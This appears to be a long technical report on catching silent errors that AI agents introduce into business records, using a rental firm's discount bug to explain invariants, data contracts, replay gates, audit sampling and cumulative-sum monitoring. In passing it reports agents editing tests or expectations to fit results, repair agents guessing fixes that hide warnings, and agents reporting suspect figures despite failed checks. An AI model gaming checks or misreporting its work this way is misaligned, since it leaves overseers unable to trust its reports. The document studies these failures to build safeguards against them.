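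Internal rules have a logical limit that better rules of the same kind won't remove. Suppose the customer on contract 1187 had signed for a discount of 0.1% instead of 10%. A stored value of 0.10 and an invoice for €249.75 would then be correct, and the firm's database would hold exactly the same values as it does after the agent's mistake. A program that reads only the database must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't accept the correct invoice and reject the wrong one.

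An internal rule is a function c(D) of the records D alone, while correctness depends on both D and the facts F. If the same D is right under F₁ and wrong under F₂, c(D) is the same in both cases, whatever rule c is chosen.

A mismatch between the billing program and the contract program shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the customer had signed for 0.1%, the contract program's 10% would be the error. A failed internal rule is therefore good evidence of a problem, but passing many such rules is weak evidence that the records are true.

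### Comparing records with outside evidence

Finding out whether the customer should pay €225 requires checking the signed contract. Other facts require other sources. A bank statement shows what customers paid, a supplier's invoice shows what the firm bought, and a count in the yard shows how many machines are there.

A program can't compare an invoice with a scanned contract until the contract's terms are in a form it can read. If an agent extracts the discount for each check, it may misread the contract, and the misreading can match an error elsewhere and hide it. It would be safer to extract the price, discount and dates once, when the customer signs, and have a person confirm them. The firm would then store the confirmed terms where the agents that maintain the system can read them but not change them.

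At three minutes per contract, checking the 320 discounted contracts would take one person 16 hours, and checking all 4,000 would take 200 hours. The firm could start with the 320, but those exclude any customer whose discount never reached the database, so it should also check a sample of the rest.

The program also has to compare each invoice with the right contract. On a smaller set of FinBalance tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. A stronger instruction to cite carefully improved this by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents improved it by 26.4 points. At the rental firm, a program should find the contract by its number instead of having an agent choose which document looks relevant.

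Programs should do the comparison wherever it only requires arithmetic. Tumpati and colleagues found that, across the six models, 98% of attempts correctly identified a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with its transactions, but only 60% identified an invoice whose lines, tax and total didn't add up. A short program would find every such invoice. Only 23% of attempts identified tax claims that the supporting documents didn't justify, and a check for those is harder to code. A firm with many such claims would still need an accountant to review some of them.

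### Where the rules come from

The people who know the business are the obvious source of rules. An accountant at the rental firm could probably list twenty conditions that the books must meet at the end of each month. Many rules are also already written down. Lou and colleagues found that 87% of the silent failures they studied broke a promise stated explicitly in the system's documentation, interface descriptions or settings. People had written these promises for other people to read, often vaguely, so no program enforced them. Contracts, price policies and tax rules probably have the same problem.

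People also forget things and can't easily list failures that nobody has imagined, as Wu's silent incidents showed. This is a good reason to look for additional rules automatically.

One way to choose rules is to observe what a system normally does. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known program of this type. Daikon records the values that a program computes and tests them against 75 kinds of possible rule. For instance, a value may always lie in a certain range, or one value may always be a linear function of another. Daikon reports the rules that held in every observation and are unlikely to have held by chance. It can also read spreadsheet data.

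Rules inferred from observed runs describe what happened, which may not be what must happen. Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a program that stores a list of items. Daikon reported that no stored item was ever empty, which was true only because the test had never added an empty one.

Daikon would also have missed the discount error, even with clean data from before the change. For machines at €250, it could have found this rule:

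invoice = 250 − 2.5 × discount

A discount of 10 gives €225, which is right. After the change, a discount of 0.10 gives €249.75, but the rule still holds because it describes the billing program's formula, which the agent never changed.

A second method starts from software tests. Programmers write tests to state what a program should do, but each test covers only a few examples. Lou and colleagues found that in 73% of their cases, at least one test already covered the rule that the system later broke. Their tool, Oathkeeper, runs the test for an old bug on the software before and after the repair. It keeps rules about the order of events if they hold after the repair but not before. These rules detected six of seven later failures, all with different causes from the old bugs.

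Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, went further and turned the tests themselves into rules. Their tool, T2C, replaces the particular values in a test with variables, so that the same check can run on live data. They reproduced 20 real silent failures in four large systems and compared the methods:

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Failures detected, out of 20 | False alarms, as a share of checks |
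|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests (T2C) | 672 | 15 | 0.6% to 3.2% |
| Past failures (Oathkeeper) | 3,264 | 5 | 3.9% to 17.9% |
| Observed program values | 116,852 | 3 | 4.7% to 22.8% |

The mined rules were by far the most numerous and the least useful. One was that a cache's size never equals a certain time interval, though the two are unrelated. T2C missed five failures because the software had no test for the broken behavior, or had one too poor to convert. For the rental firm, a useful test would sign a contract with a 10% discount, run the billing program and check that it bills €225. A test that only puts the number 10 into the billing formula would produce a rule that misses the discount error.

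Language models can improve this conversion because they use names and comments to work out what a test is for. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to a list and then expects the list to have a length of 1. A simpler tool might conclude that the length always equals the number added. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write checking programs from 400 tests. Each program can keep its own account of what the system should contain, such as a count that changes as items are added and removed. FlyCatcher produced 334 programs, of which 300 proved correct on other tests, 2.6 times as many correct programs as T2C produced. Each program cost $0.60 on average. About one in ten was wrong, so an operator should still review them before relying on their alarms.

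Language models can also propose rules from a table and a description of its columns. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on three public datasets with 42 known rules. The model receives 100 sample rows and proposes rules as code. A program tests each rule on the whole table and returns up to 20 rows that break it. The model can then revise the rule up to three times.

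The researchers then measured how well the rules separated valid rows from invalid ones in data the models hadn't seen. Rules about which categories can occur together caught 44% of the invalid rows when they came from a single request without any testing. With the full procedure, they caught 97% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 96% for Claude Sonnet 5. Equations from a single request caught at least 92%, and those from the full procedure caught nearly all.

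These results are good, but the tables came with detailed descriptions, which many business databases lack. The method also works on one row at a time, so it can't produce a rule such as "one invoice per contract and month". *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes an earlier system that also uses language models to write data checks. Its results were more uneven, with scores for finding errors ranging from 0.59 to a perfect 1.00 across ten datasets. The score accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

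### Rules learned from damaged records

Any method that learns rules from existing records assumes that most of those records are right. If an error has been in the system for long enough, the method will learn it as a rule.

The procedure that Zhao and colleagues used shows how this could happen at the rental firm. It keeps a rule only if at most 0.5% of the rows break it. Suppose the firm runs it on the first month of invoices after the discount change. The agent has updated the field's description, so the model knows that discounts are now fractions and proposes the correct rule:

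invoice = list price × (1 − discount)

The 320 overcharged invoices break this rule. They make up 8% of the month's 4,000 invoices, so the program rejects it and returns 20 of the overcharged invoices as counterexamples. The model could then revise the rule to fit them:

invoice = list price × (1 − discount/100)

All 4,000 invoices satisfy the new rule, including the undiscounted ones, for which both formulas give €250. The firm would now have an automatic check that enforces the error. If someone repaired the billing program, the check would flag 320 correct invoices as wrong.

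Even with a year of history, a single month of damage would make the procedure reject the correct rule. If eleven months are good and one is bad, 320 of 48,000 invoices break the rule. That is 0.67%, still above the limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can pass their test by fitting the data without being right.

The same problem arises when a model derives rules from software that may contain a bug. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it, and asked them to write precise conditions that a checking tool could test the program against. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, and the models weren't told which.

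Some of the models' conditions accepted wrong programs, either because they were too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's behavior into them. Wang and colleagues tried two advanced prompting methods, one of which had the model work out the expected behavior from the requirement alone before it saw the code. Neither method fully solved the problem.

The rental firm can lower the risk by deriving its price rules only from signed contracts and then checking the database against them. When existing records break a proposed rule, a person should look at some of those records before anyone relaxes the rule. In the example above, a person who opened a single contract would see that the first formula was right and the invoices were wrong. Mined rules are still useful as questions for someone who knows the business, such as "Why do discounts never exceed 0.10?"

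### How false alarms limit the number of rules

Every rule that sometimes fails on correct records uses up someone's time. If n is the number of records that each rule tests in a month, f is the share of tests that end in a false alarm, and C is the number of alarms that staff can investigate, then:

number of rules ≤ C / (n × f)

Suppose the rental firm can investigate 100 alarms a month and tests each rule on all 4,000 invoices. With a false alarm rate of 1%, each rule produces 40 false alarms, so the firm can run two rules. With a rate of 0.01%, it can run 250. At 22.8%, the worst rate for the mined rules in the comparison with T2C, a single rule would produce 912 false alarms a month.

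A few bad rules often cause most of the false alarms, so averages can make the problem look worse than it is. On one system, ZooKeeper, T2C's rules raised 403 false alarms in half an hour, nearly all from two tests. Removing or repairing those two would have prevented most of the false alarms. Grouping alarms by cause also helps, since the 320 wrong invoices need only one investigation.

A strong rule can flag legitimate exceptions. If a manager takes €20 off an invoice because a machine broke down, the total no longer matches the signed contract. It would be better to record the €20 as a separate credit with the manager's name on it than to loosen the rule. The rental charge then still has to match the contract exactly, and a second rule can require every credit to have an approval. Allowing differences of up to €25 would let the discount error through, and ignoring failures unless they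 exceed 1% of invoices would hide any error that affects fewer than 40 customers.

Rules without legitimate exceptions are worth adding even if records seldom break them, because running them takes almost no resources. The firm still has to prove that each rule can flag a violation, since a faulty rule raises no alerts, just like one that every record satisfies. Rules that do have exceptions need staff time, which is scarce, and most of it should go to comparisons with contracts, bank statements and other outside evidence.

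## Controlling changes to data structure and code

Invariants test records that already exist, so by the time a comparison with the signed contracts fails, the rental firm may have sent 320 wrong invoices. A change gate, an automatic test that a change must pass before it takes effect, can stop the error earlier. The gate needs to test different things for different kinds of change, because some schema changes stop the programs that use the data and others leave everything running.

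### Which schema changes break loudly

| Change | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Added field | A new field for the delivery date | Silent and mostly harmless, since existing programs ignore it |
| Removed field | The discount field disappears | Loud, unless a program treats a missing discount as zero |
| Renamed field | "discount" becomes "discount_rate" | Loud, with the same exception |
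| Split or merged fields | One address field becomes street and city | Loud if the old name disappears, silent if it stays and now holds only the street |
| Changed type | The number 10 becomes the text "10%" | Often loud, but some programs convert the text without warning |
| Changed unit | 10 becomes 0.10 | Silent |
| Changed meaning | The discount field starts to include one-off credits | Silent |

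Whether a change causes an error also depends on how strictly the receiving program checks requests. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a test of 15 public research APIs, which are interfaces that let one program request data from another. Each API was sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong filter, reported success and returned the count for the whole database. One count was 691 times too large. A renamed filter would have the same effect on any program that still used the old name.

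Upgrades to the underlying software can also change results without producing an error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues collected 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, which many business programs run on, in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026). One change made Python's sum function more accurate, so its totals no longer match those already stored in a ledger.

Schema changes are common, but most are additions, a harmless kind of change. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017) found that all 100 applications it examined had changed their schemas, on average about 28 times. In *An Empirical Study on the Design and Evolution of NoSQL Database Schemas* (2020), additions made up more than half of the changes in nine of ten projects. Studies like these are based on the declared schema, so they probably miss most changes to the unit or meaning of the data. Nobody seems to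 know how common those changes are.

People have had a reason to leave schemas alone, because changing a schema means changing all the code that interacts with the database, as Qiu, Li and Su point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code*. Vassiliadis, Zarras and Skoulis (2016) found that schemas tend to be rigid, which they attribute to the effect of schema changes on the surrounding code. Agents make code easier to rewrite, so this reluctance to change schemas may weaken. The rental firm's agent converted the discount field just to make the database more consistent.

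Tidying also seems to be where agents are weakest compared with people. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counted potential breaking changes, such as a removed function or a changed parameter, in open-source Python projects. Overall, agents introduced them in 3.45% of their file changes and people in 7.40%. But when restructuring existing code, the rates were 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for people, and for routine chores, 9.35% and 4.95%. The confidence scores attached to the agents' work were of little use, since 99.9% of the proposed changes scored 8, 9 or 10. The study looked only at the structure of the code, so it would not have counted a change in a unit of measurement.

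### Automatic repairs that guess

Suppose the rental firm's agent had also renamed the field, so that "discount" with a value of 10 became "discount_rate" with a value of 0.10. The billing program would stop because it couldn't find "discount". If another agent repairs failed programs, it would read the error message, find a field with a similar name and change one line of the billing program. That repair would remove the only warning the firm had. The program would run again, deduct 0.10% instead of 10%, and send 320 invoices for €249.75.

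The error message doesn't contain enough information for a safe repair. It shows that one field is gone, and the schema shows that another is new. The change could be a rename, a replacement that uses a different unit, or a removal and an unrelated addition.

Models sometimes pick the wrong field even when nothing has changed. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick had to count the orders above a certain amount. In 2 of 30 runs, it filtered on the order's ID number (ORD_ID) instead of its amount (ORD_AMT). Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but a repair agent has to choose between similar field names like these whenever a field disappears.

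Several companies now sell automatic repair for data pipelines, which are chains of programs that each process the output of the one before. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight commercial platforms and describes the full repair cycle: detecting a fault, diagnosing it, approving a repair, carrying it out, and verifying that the system has recovered. If the verification checks only that the program finishes, it will miss a repair that maps data to the wrong fields.

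The more careful designs check repairs before they affect live data. Databricks, one of the eight vendors, has an agent that tests proposed fixes on a copy of the data and applies them once a user approves. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) proposes that an engineer write the acceptance test, the agent work on a separate branch of the data, and the engineer supervise the merge. *Grounded Inference* (2026) describes an agent that writes new code for reading changed data, then checks the output against rules from the supplier's documentation, which gives it an outside source for what a field means. If the supplier hasn't documented the change, the agent has to guess the meaning from the data alone.

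Sometimes an upgrade breaks a program and no correct repair is available. This was true of seven of Chen and colleagues' 66 repair tasks, where the right outcome was to release nothing. A repair agent therefore needs a way to stop, and the surrounding software has to enforce that stop.

In experiments by Dip and colleagues, enforcing a consistency check prevented far more wrong answers than warning the agent that the check had failed. Seven open models counted records through an API with hidden faults. With no protection, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. With a warning, 70.1% were still wrong, because agents usually reported the suspect number anyway. Telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" lowered this to 18.2%. When the software withheld any number that failed the check, only 1.7% were wrong. Wrong answers were mostly replaced by no answer rather than by correct ones.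 For the rental firm, enforcement would mean holding back 320 invoices until someone confirms what "discount_rate" contains, but a late invoice is usually easier to put right than a wrong one that the customer has paid.

### Data contracts and staged migration

A data contract is a formal description of what the producer of some data promises to the programs that use it. *AI-Driven Generation of Data Contracts in Modern Data Engineering Systems* (2025) defines it as covering both the schema and its meaning, usually in a form that a program can read. For the rental firm's discount, it might contain:

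| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | discount_percent |
| Type and range | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Unit | Percent of the list price, so 10 means 10% |
| Meaning | The discount in the signed contract, excluding one-off credits |
| Source | The confirmed terms of the signed contract |
| Programs that read it | Contract program, billing program |
| Version | 3 |

Many tools enforce only part of such a contract. The tool in *Shift schema drift left* (2026) checks names, types, structure and whether a field may be empty, but by design it does not check valid ranges or other rules about content. A range rule would have rejected the negative energy consumption figure that, according to *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025), reached financial dashboards and delayed regulatory filings by weeks.

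A program can't tell from the number 0.10 which unit it is in. The firm can get around this by putting the unit in the field's name and forbidding any change of unit or meaning under an existing name. An agent that wants fractions then has to create a new field called "discount_fraction". Instead of silently changing the unit, the agent adds a field, which is harmless, and then removes the old one, which causes visible errors in any program that still uses it.

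*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) describes contract checks on the code, on the stored tables before a run starts, and on the data that the run produces. In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026), the system checks the data from a run before saving any results, so a failed check leaves the old data in place.

With the contract written, the rental firm can move from percentages to fractions in stages:

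1. Add "discount_fraction" beside "discount_percent", with its own contract stating that 0.10 means 10%.
2. Fill the new field from the old one, and have every program that writes a discount write both. Each night, test that discount_percent = 100 × discount_fraction for every customer.
3. Find every program that reads the old field, using lineage records, the code and the database's log of queries. Prepare a version of each that reads the new field.
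4. Run the old and new versions on the same past work and compare the results before the new one takes over.
5. Block access to the old field, wait until every scheduled job has run, and then delete it.

An agent can easily overlook the billing program in step 3 if repeated edits have scattered the discount calculation across the code. The program then keeps reading "discount_percent", which still holds 10, so the invoices stay correct. When the firm blocks the old field in step 5, the program stops with an error, and somebody finds the omission before any customer pays too much. The firm must not let the repair agent guess at a fix, because a guess could recreate the original error.

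The waiting period has to be longer than the gap between runs of the least frequent job. A program that prepares the annual accounts may read discounts only once a year. Blocking access before deleting the data makes a mistake easy to undo, because the data is still there. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) describes a similar process for factory data, in which the operator notifies the users of an old contract, moves them off it, and then allows a grace period.

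The main drawback is that the firm has two copies of each discount during the move, and they can differ. The nightly test in step 2 checks for this, but an agent may also abandon the job halfway and leave both fields in use for years. A deadline for step 5, with an alert if it is missed, would prevent that.

### Replaying last month's work

The comparison in step 4 is worth running for any change that could affect customers or the accounts, including changes to code alone. The rental firm's gate could work like this:

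1. Copy the records as they stood at the start of last month, along with everything that arrived during the month.
2. Make a second copy and apply the proposed change to it.
3. Run every program that depends on the changed data or code on both copies, with email and bank connections switched off.
4. Compare the results item by item.

With the original discount change, 3,680 invoices stay the same and 320 rise from €225 to €249.75. The gate detects this error before any customer receives a wrong invoice.

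The third step has to include programs that the agent didn't change. The billing program was unchanged, so a gate that tested only the changed code would have run the contract program and approved the update.

Some outputs differ between runs even when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues ran a set of programs in two environments that should have been equivalent, and 43 of the 3,241 outputs differed. All 43 came from four tasks with naturally varying output, such as the names of temporary files. The firm can find such variation by replaying the old version twice and comparing the outputs. If a language model does part of the work, reusing its recorded replies keeps random differences out of the comparison, but this doesn't test changes to the model or its instructions.

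A bigger weakness is that an ordinary month may not include the cases a change would break. Chen and colleagues measured this with program repairs. They built most of the repairs from prepared pieces of code, which allowed them to test every combination. A gate that checked each repaired program on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced that share to 6.5%. The gate rejected about 1% of correct repairs with or without that input.

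A model can write the extra inputs instead of a person. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three inputs per task after seeing the release note and the requirement but not the program. With these inputs, 7.0% of the wrong repairs went undetected. The expected results came from running the old program, so the model didn't have to work them out. At the rental firm, useful additions to last month's invoices might include a discount of 0.5%, a contract that ends mid-month and a customer with two contracts.

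These gates still miss some errors. Chen and colleagues also made wrong repairs that gave the same results as the old program on typical inputs, and an average of 16.8% of these passed with the extra input. When models wrote whole programs themselves, the extra input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna wrote just 23 wrong programs, so the second result is uncertain. It may mean that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to catch.

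### Telling an intended difference from an error

A replay finds differences, and many changes are supposed to make a difference. If no person reads the comparison, the gate needs to know in advance what the change should do. For each past item x, the task can declare an expected effect e(x), and the gate then tests whether:

new(x) − old(x) = e(x)

Changing a unit should not change any invoice, so e(x) is zero and the 320 differences of €24.75 all fail. Now suppose the firm raises its list price from €250 to €260, and the same update contains the discount error. Invoices without a discount should rise by €10 and discounted ones by €9, from €225 to €234. With the error, the discounted invoices rise by €34.74, to €259.74. A list of changed invoices would contain all 4,000, so the error would be easy to miss, but comparing each change with e(x) picks out the 320 that are wrong.

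*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests which pass on the old code and fail on the new. If the stated purpose of a change is to restructure code or remove unused code, the system treats any difference in behavior as suspicious. For other changes, language models and fixed rules estimate whether the difference is intended, which cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. The team then asked 41 engineers about the most suspicious differences. Eight were real bugs, and four of these would have caused serious failures. Even after filtering, about four in five of the differences were not confirmed as bugs.

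Automatic checks are not yet reliable enough to decide alone whether a change breaks something. In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present ORION, which has a model list the behaviors that a change should preserve and those it should alter. ORION then runs tests on the old and new versions of the code, and a model judges any differences that fixed rules can't settle. On 154 real changes, half of which had broken something, ORION found 64% of the harmful ones, and 59% of its warnings were right. The same model found only 18% when it read the description and the code without running both versions. Fu and colleagues recommend that developers review ORION's findings and that ORION not block changes itself.

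To prevent false rejections, Chen and colleagues asked the model that wrote the extra inputs to mark those for which the old result no longer applied. But the model tended to exclude the inputs that exposed the change, and the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

For invoices, the rental firm can avoid most of these judgments by blocking every difference that the task didn't declare. The declaration must exist before the replay runs, and agents must not be able to edit it afterwards, since they might change it to fit the results, as agents sometimes do with tests. For price changes, it should come from a signed amendment or a manager's decision. Any remaining differences go to a person, grouped into one question such as "320 invoices rise from €225 to €249.75. Is this expected?" Engineers at Meta needed only a few minutes to dismiss such a question when the change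 was intended.

The old version can also be wrong. If the discount error has been live for a month, a correct repair will lower 320 invoices by €24.75, and a gate that allows no differences will block it. The firm can avoid this by taking the expected amounts from the signed contracts instead of last month's invoices.

### PatchWrite's test of small, checked edits

Another way to control changes is to limit how much an agent can alter at once. In the document-editing experiments, GPT 5.4 often rewrote whole files to change them, which gives a model many chances to damage something unrelated. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested an alternative on scientific manuscripts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that a program compiles into a finished document. The model may replace one continuous block of up to 40 lines. PatchWrite keeps the edit only if the document compiles without serious errors,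 every citation is on an approved list, and every reported number appears in the experiment's log. Otherwise, it restores the last good version.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short manuscripts, creating 192 repair jobs. Each manuscript also contained an unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers. Rewriting the whole section repaired the fault but changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 jobs, while PatchWrite left the sentence intact every time. Both methods produced documents that compiled, so checking for successful compilation would not have caught the unwanted change.

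Yang scripted both repairs, programming the whole-section version to change the 12 to a 16 and the PatchWrite version to make the right edit. The comparison therefore shows that the mechanism can preserve unrelated text, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would damage that text.

A second test let models write the edits:

| Model | Edits accepted | Accepted edits that fixed the fault |
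|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 93.75% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, with clearer instructions | 100% | 84.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, with clearer instructions | 87.5% | 91.1% |

All of Qwen's rejected edits were attempts to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which PatchWrite doesn't allow. Adding one sentence to the instructions solved this, but the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault then fell. This was mostly because Qwen disabled a faulty line without removing it, which Yang's strict test counted as a failure. In normal use, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section when it rejects an edit, which brings back the original danger. A billing system would do better to leave the old version in place and report the failure.

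The checks also accepted some wrong edits. In one case, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different claim in the same manuscript. The citation was on the approved list, so the edit passed. At the rental firm, a check that only confirms that a discount appears in some signed contract would likewise accept one customer's discount on another customer's invoice.

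Yang, who is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its writing software, suggests that the same pattern could work for database changes and contracts, but says nobody on the project has built or tested this. Those uses would need different checks. Limiting the size of edits prevents an agent from altering things it should leave alone, but it would not have stopped the discount error, which was an omission.

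## How much to check, and how often

Some errors will get past every gate and invariant. People found most of the silent failures in Wu's study, so it is worth having staff look for errors, but their time is limited. Comparing all 4,000 of the rental firm's monthly invoices with the signed contracts would take 200 hours at three minutes each. The firm has to decide how many to check, which ones, and when.

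### How many invoices to sample

If a share p of the invoices is wrong, a randomly chosen invoice is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that a random sample of n invoices contains only correct ones, and so misses the error, is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects a share p of invoices, the firm needs a sample of roughly 3/p invoices to keep the chance of missing it at 5% or less. The discount error affects 320 of 4,000 invoices, or 8%. With a sample of 36, the chance of missing it is 0.92³⁶ = 0.0497, so the firm has a 95% chance of catching it. Checking the 36 invoices takes less than two hours.

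This assumes that the checker recognizes a wrong invoice, which requires comparing it with the signed contract. Someone who compares the invoices with the discount field in the database will find 0.10% in both places and approve all 36. If the checker uses the contract but overlooks half of the wrong invoices, the share of invoices the checker would flag falls from 8% to 4%, and the sample has to grow to 74.

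Smaller errors need much larger samples. Suppose an agent removes the discount of only ten customers, so that p is 0.25%. The formula then gives 1,197 invoices. It slightly overstates the work, because it allows the same invoice to come up twice. When each invoice can come up only once, the chance of missing all ten is:

(4000 − n)/4000 × (3999 − n)/3999 × … × (3991 − n)/3991

The chance of missing every wrong invoice falls to 5% when the firm checks about 1,035 invoices, which takes 52 hours. If only one invoice were wrong, the firm would have to check 3,800 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

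The number of records to check depends less on the size of the business than people tend to expect. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US government's audit office, says a sample need not be a fixed percentage of the records. If 8% of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 36 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the firm sends 4,000 invoices a month or 400,000.

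The manual calls this method discovery sampling. The auditor checks random items until one is wrong, then extends the review, perhaps to all the records. If the whole sample is correct, the auditor concludes only that errors are rarer than the rate the sample was designed to catch. The rental firm could find that all 36 invoices in its sample are correct and still have 300 wrong ones. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) requires auditors to allow for this uncertainty even when they find no errors.

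Small samples become more useful when the firm repeats them. If the same ten customers pay too much every month, a sample of 36 has only a 9% chance of including one of them, but a firm that samples every month will find the error after about a year on average. By then it owes the ten customers roughly €3,000, a loss it can probably accept.

The choice of invoices must be random, and agents must not be able to predict or influence it. GAO gives the same advice about the managers of an audited agency.

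### Giving some records a higher chance of selection

Simple random sampling works badly when one change can do far more damage than the rest. Suppose agents make 2,000 changes each month, and one of them alters the discount field and affects 320 invoices, while each of the others affects a single record. A random sample of 36 changes has a 1.8% chance of including the discount change.

The firm can instead select each change with a probability proportional to the number of records that depend on it. The record counts add up to 1,999 + 320 = 2,319, so each draw has a 320/2,319 = 13.8% chance of selecting the discount change. After 21 draws, the firm has a 95% chance of having selected it at least once.

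Auditors do the same with money. In monetary unit sampling, each euro is equally likely to be selected, so a €20,000 purchase is 80 times as likely to come up as a €250 invoice. The formula for missing an error still applies, but p is now the share of the money in wrong records. This method suits accounts because their errors are usually zero or small but can be large, as *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out. A simple random sample will usually miss the rare large error and make the books look better than they are.

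The weights come from the same records the firm is trying to check. If an agent enters a €20,000 purchase as €20, monetary unit sampling will almost never select it. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, the method usually excludes zero and negative balances, and auditors test these and possible omissions separately. For these tests, the rental firm could start from outside evidence, for instance by picking payments on the bank statement and looking for the matching entries. Weighting by dependents has a similar weakness, since a change to a field gets too little weight if the lineage records don't show that the billing program reads it.

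An AI system can help choose what to check, even if nobody knows how accurate it is. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the share of recorded money that is misstated. For the discount error, that share would be €7,920 of €999,920, or 0.79%. A person checks one transaction at a time, and after each check a program recalculates the range of plausible values for the share. The audit stops once the range is narrow enough.

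With ordinary statistics, someone who recalculates after every item and stops when the result suits them will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. The method avoids this with imaginary bets. For each possible value of the misstated share, a gambler starts with €1 and bets against that value. If that value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching €20, however long the betting goes on. The program can therefore rule out any value where the gambler has reached €20.

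The AI system gives each transaction a score for how wrong it is likely to be. Accurate scores shorten the audit. If the scores are unrelated to the real errors, one version of the method gradually stops using them, and the 5% limit still holds. The rental firm could therefore let an agent suggest suspicious invoices without relying on its judgment, as long as a person checks the selected invoices against the contracts.

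### Watching totals and distributions

A program can also watch totals, which costs almost nothing and covers every record. Whether this catches an error depends on how much the total normally varies. The discount error raises the rental firm's monthly revenue by €7,920, or 0.8%. If monthly revenue has a standard deviation of 3%, or about €30,000, its normal variation is nearly four times the size of the error. An alarm set to detect a 0.8% change would often go off when nothing was wrong.

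A cumulative-sum chart can detect a smaller shift because it adds up deviations over many months. Let zₜ be the amount by which month t's figure exceeds its normal level, in standard deviations. The chart starts at zero and follows this rule:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. While the figures are normal, subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero. After a lasting increase, the sum tends to climb, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. To detect a decrease, the operator reverses the sign of zₜ.

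For revenue, the shift is 0.8/3 = 0.27 standard deviations. With k = 0.13 and h = 6.3, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every ten years. The table compares charts with that false alarm rate to an alarm that has the same rate but checks each month separately. It assumes that total discounts normally vary by 10%, or €800 a month.

| What the program watches | Error | Shift, in standard deviations | Average wait with a single-month alarm | Average wait with a cumulative-sum chart |
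|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | All 320 customers lose their discount | 0.27 | 60 months | 31 months |
| Total discounts granted | 16 customers lose their discount | 0.5 | 34 months | 16 months |
| Total discounts granted | All 320 customers lose their discount | 9.9 | 1 month | 1 month |

The chart detects small shifts in roughly half the time, but two and a half years is still far too long for an error that costs customers €7,920 a month. Choosing a narrower measure helps much more. Either kind of alarm would detect the 99% fall in total discounts in the first month.

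A cumulative-sum chart also adds up harmless trends, such as steady growth in sales, so the operator has to adjust the normal level for growth and seasonal changes. If an agent recalculates that level from recent months, any error in those months will gradually become part of the normal level.

Totals can also stay the same while the records behind them change. If an agent doubles the discount of 160 customers to 20% and removes it for the other 160, the firm still grants €8,000 a month in discounts. A count of customers at each discount rate would reveal this. If the agent instead moves all the discounts to the wrong 320 customers, neither the total nor the counts change, and only a comparison with the contracts will reveal the error.

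### How Meta and Google look for faulty processors

Operators of large data centers face a similar problem with hardware. Some processors give wrong results without crashing or logging an error. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case at Meta in which a processor calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The result was supposed to be a file size, so the software treated the file as empty and left it out of a database.

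Google engineers called processor cores that behave like this "mercurial" in Govindaraju's *Cores that don't count* (2021). The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes their estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". Later figures are similar. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips at Google are defective, and that about 1,000 of those silently corrupt data.

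Even a faulty processor gives correct outputs nearly all the time. Mitra and colleagues tested processors known to be faulty and found a median of one wrong output every 1,220 hours of checking (820,000 per billion hours). If errors came at a steady rate, a four-hour test of such a processor would have about a 0.3% chance of detecting one.

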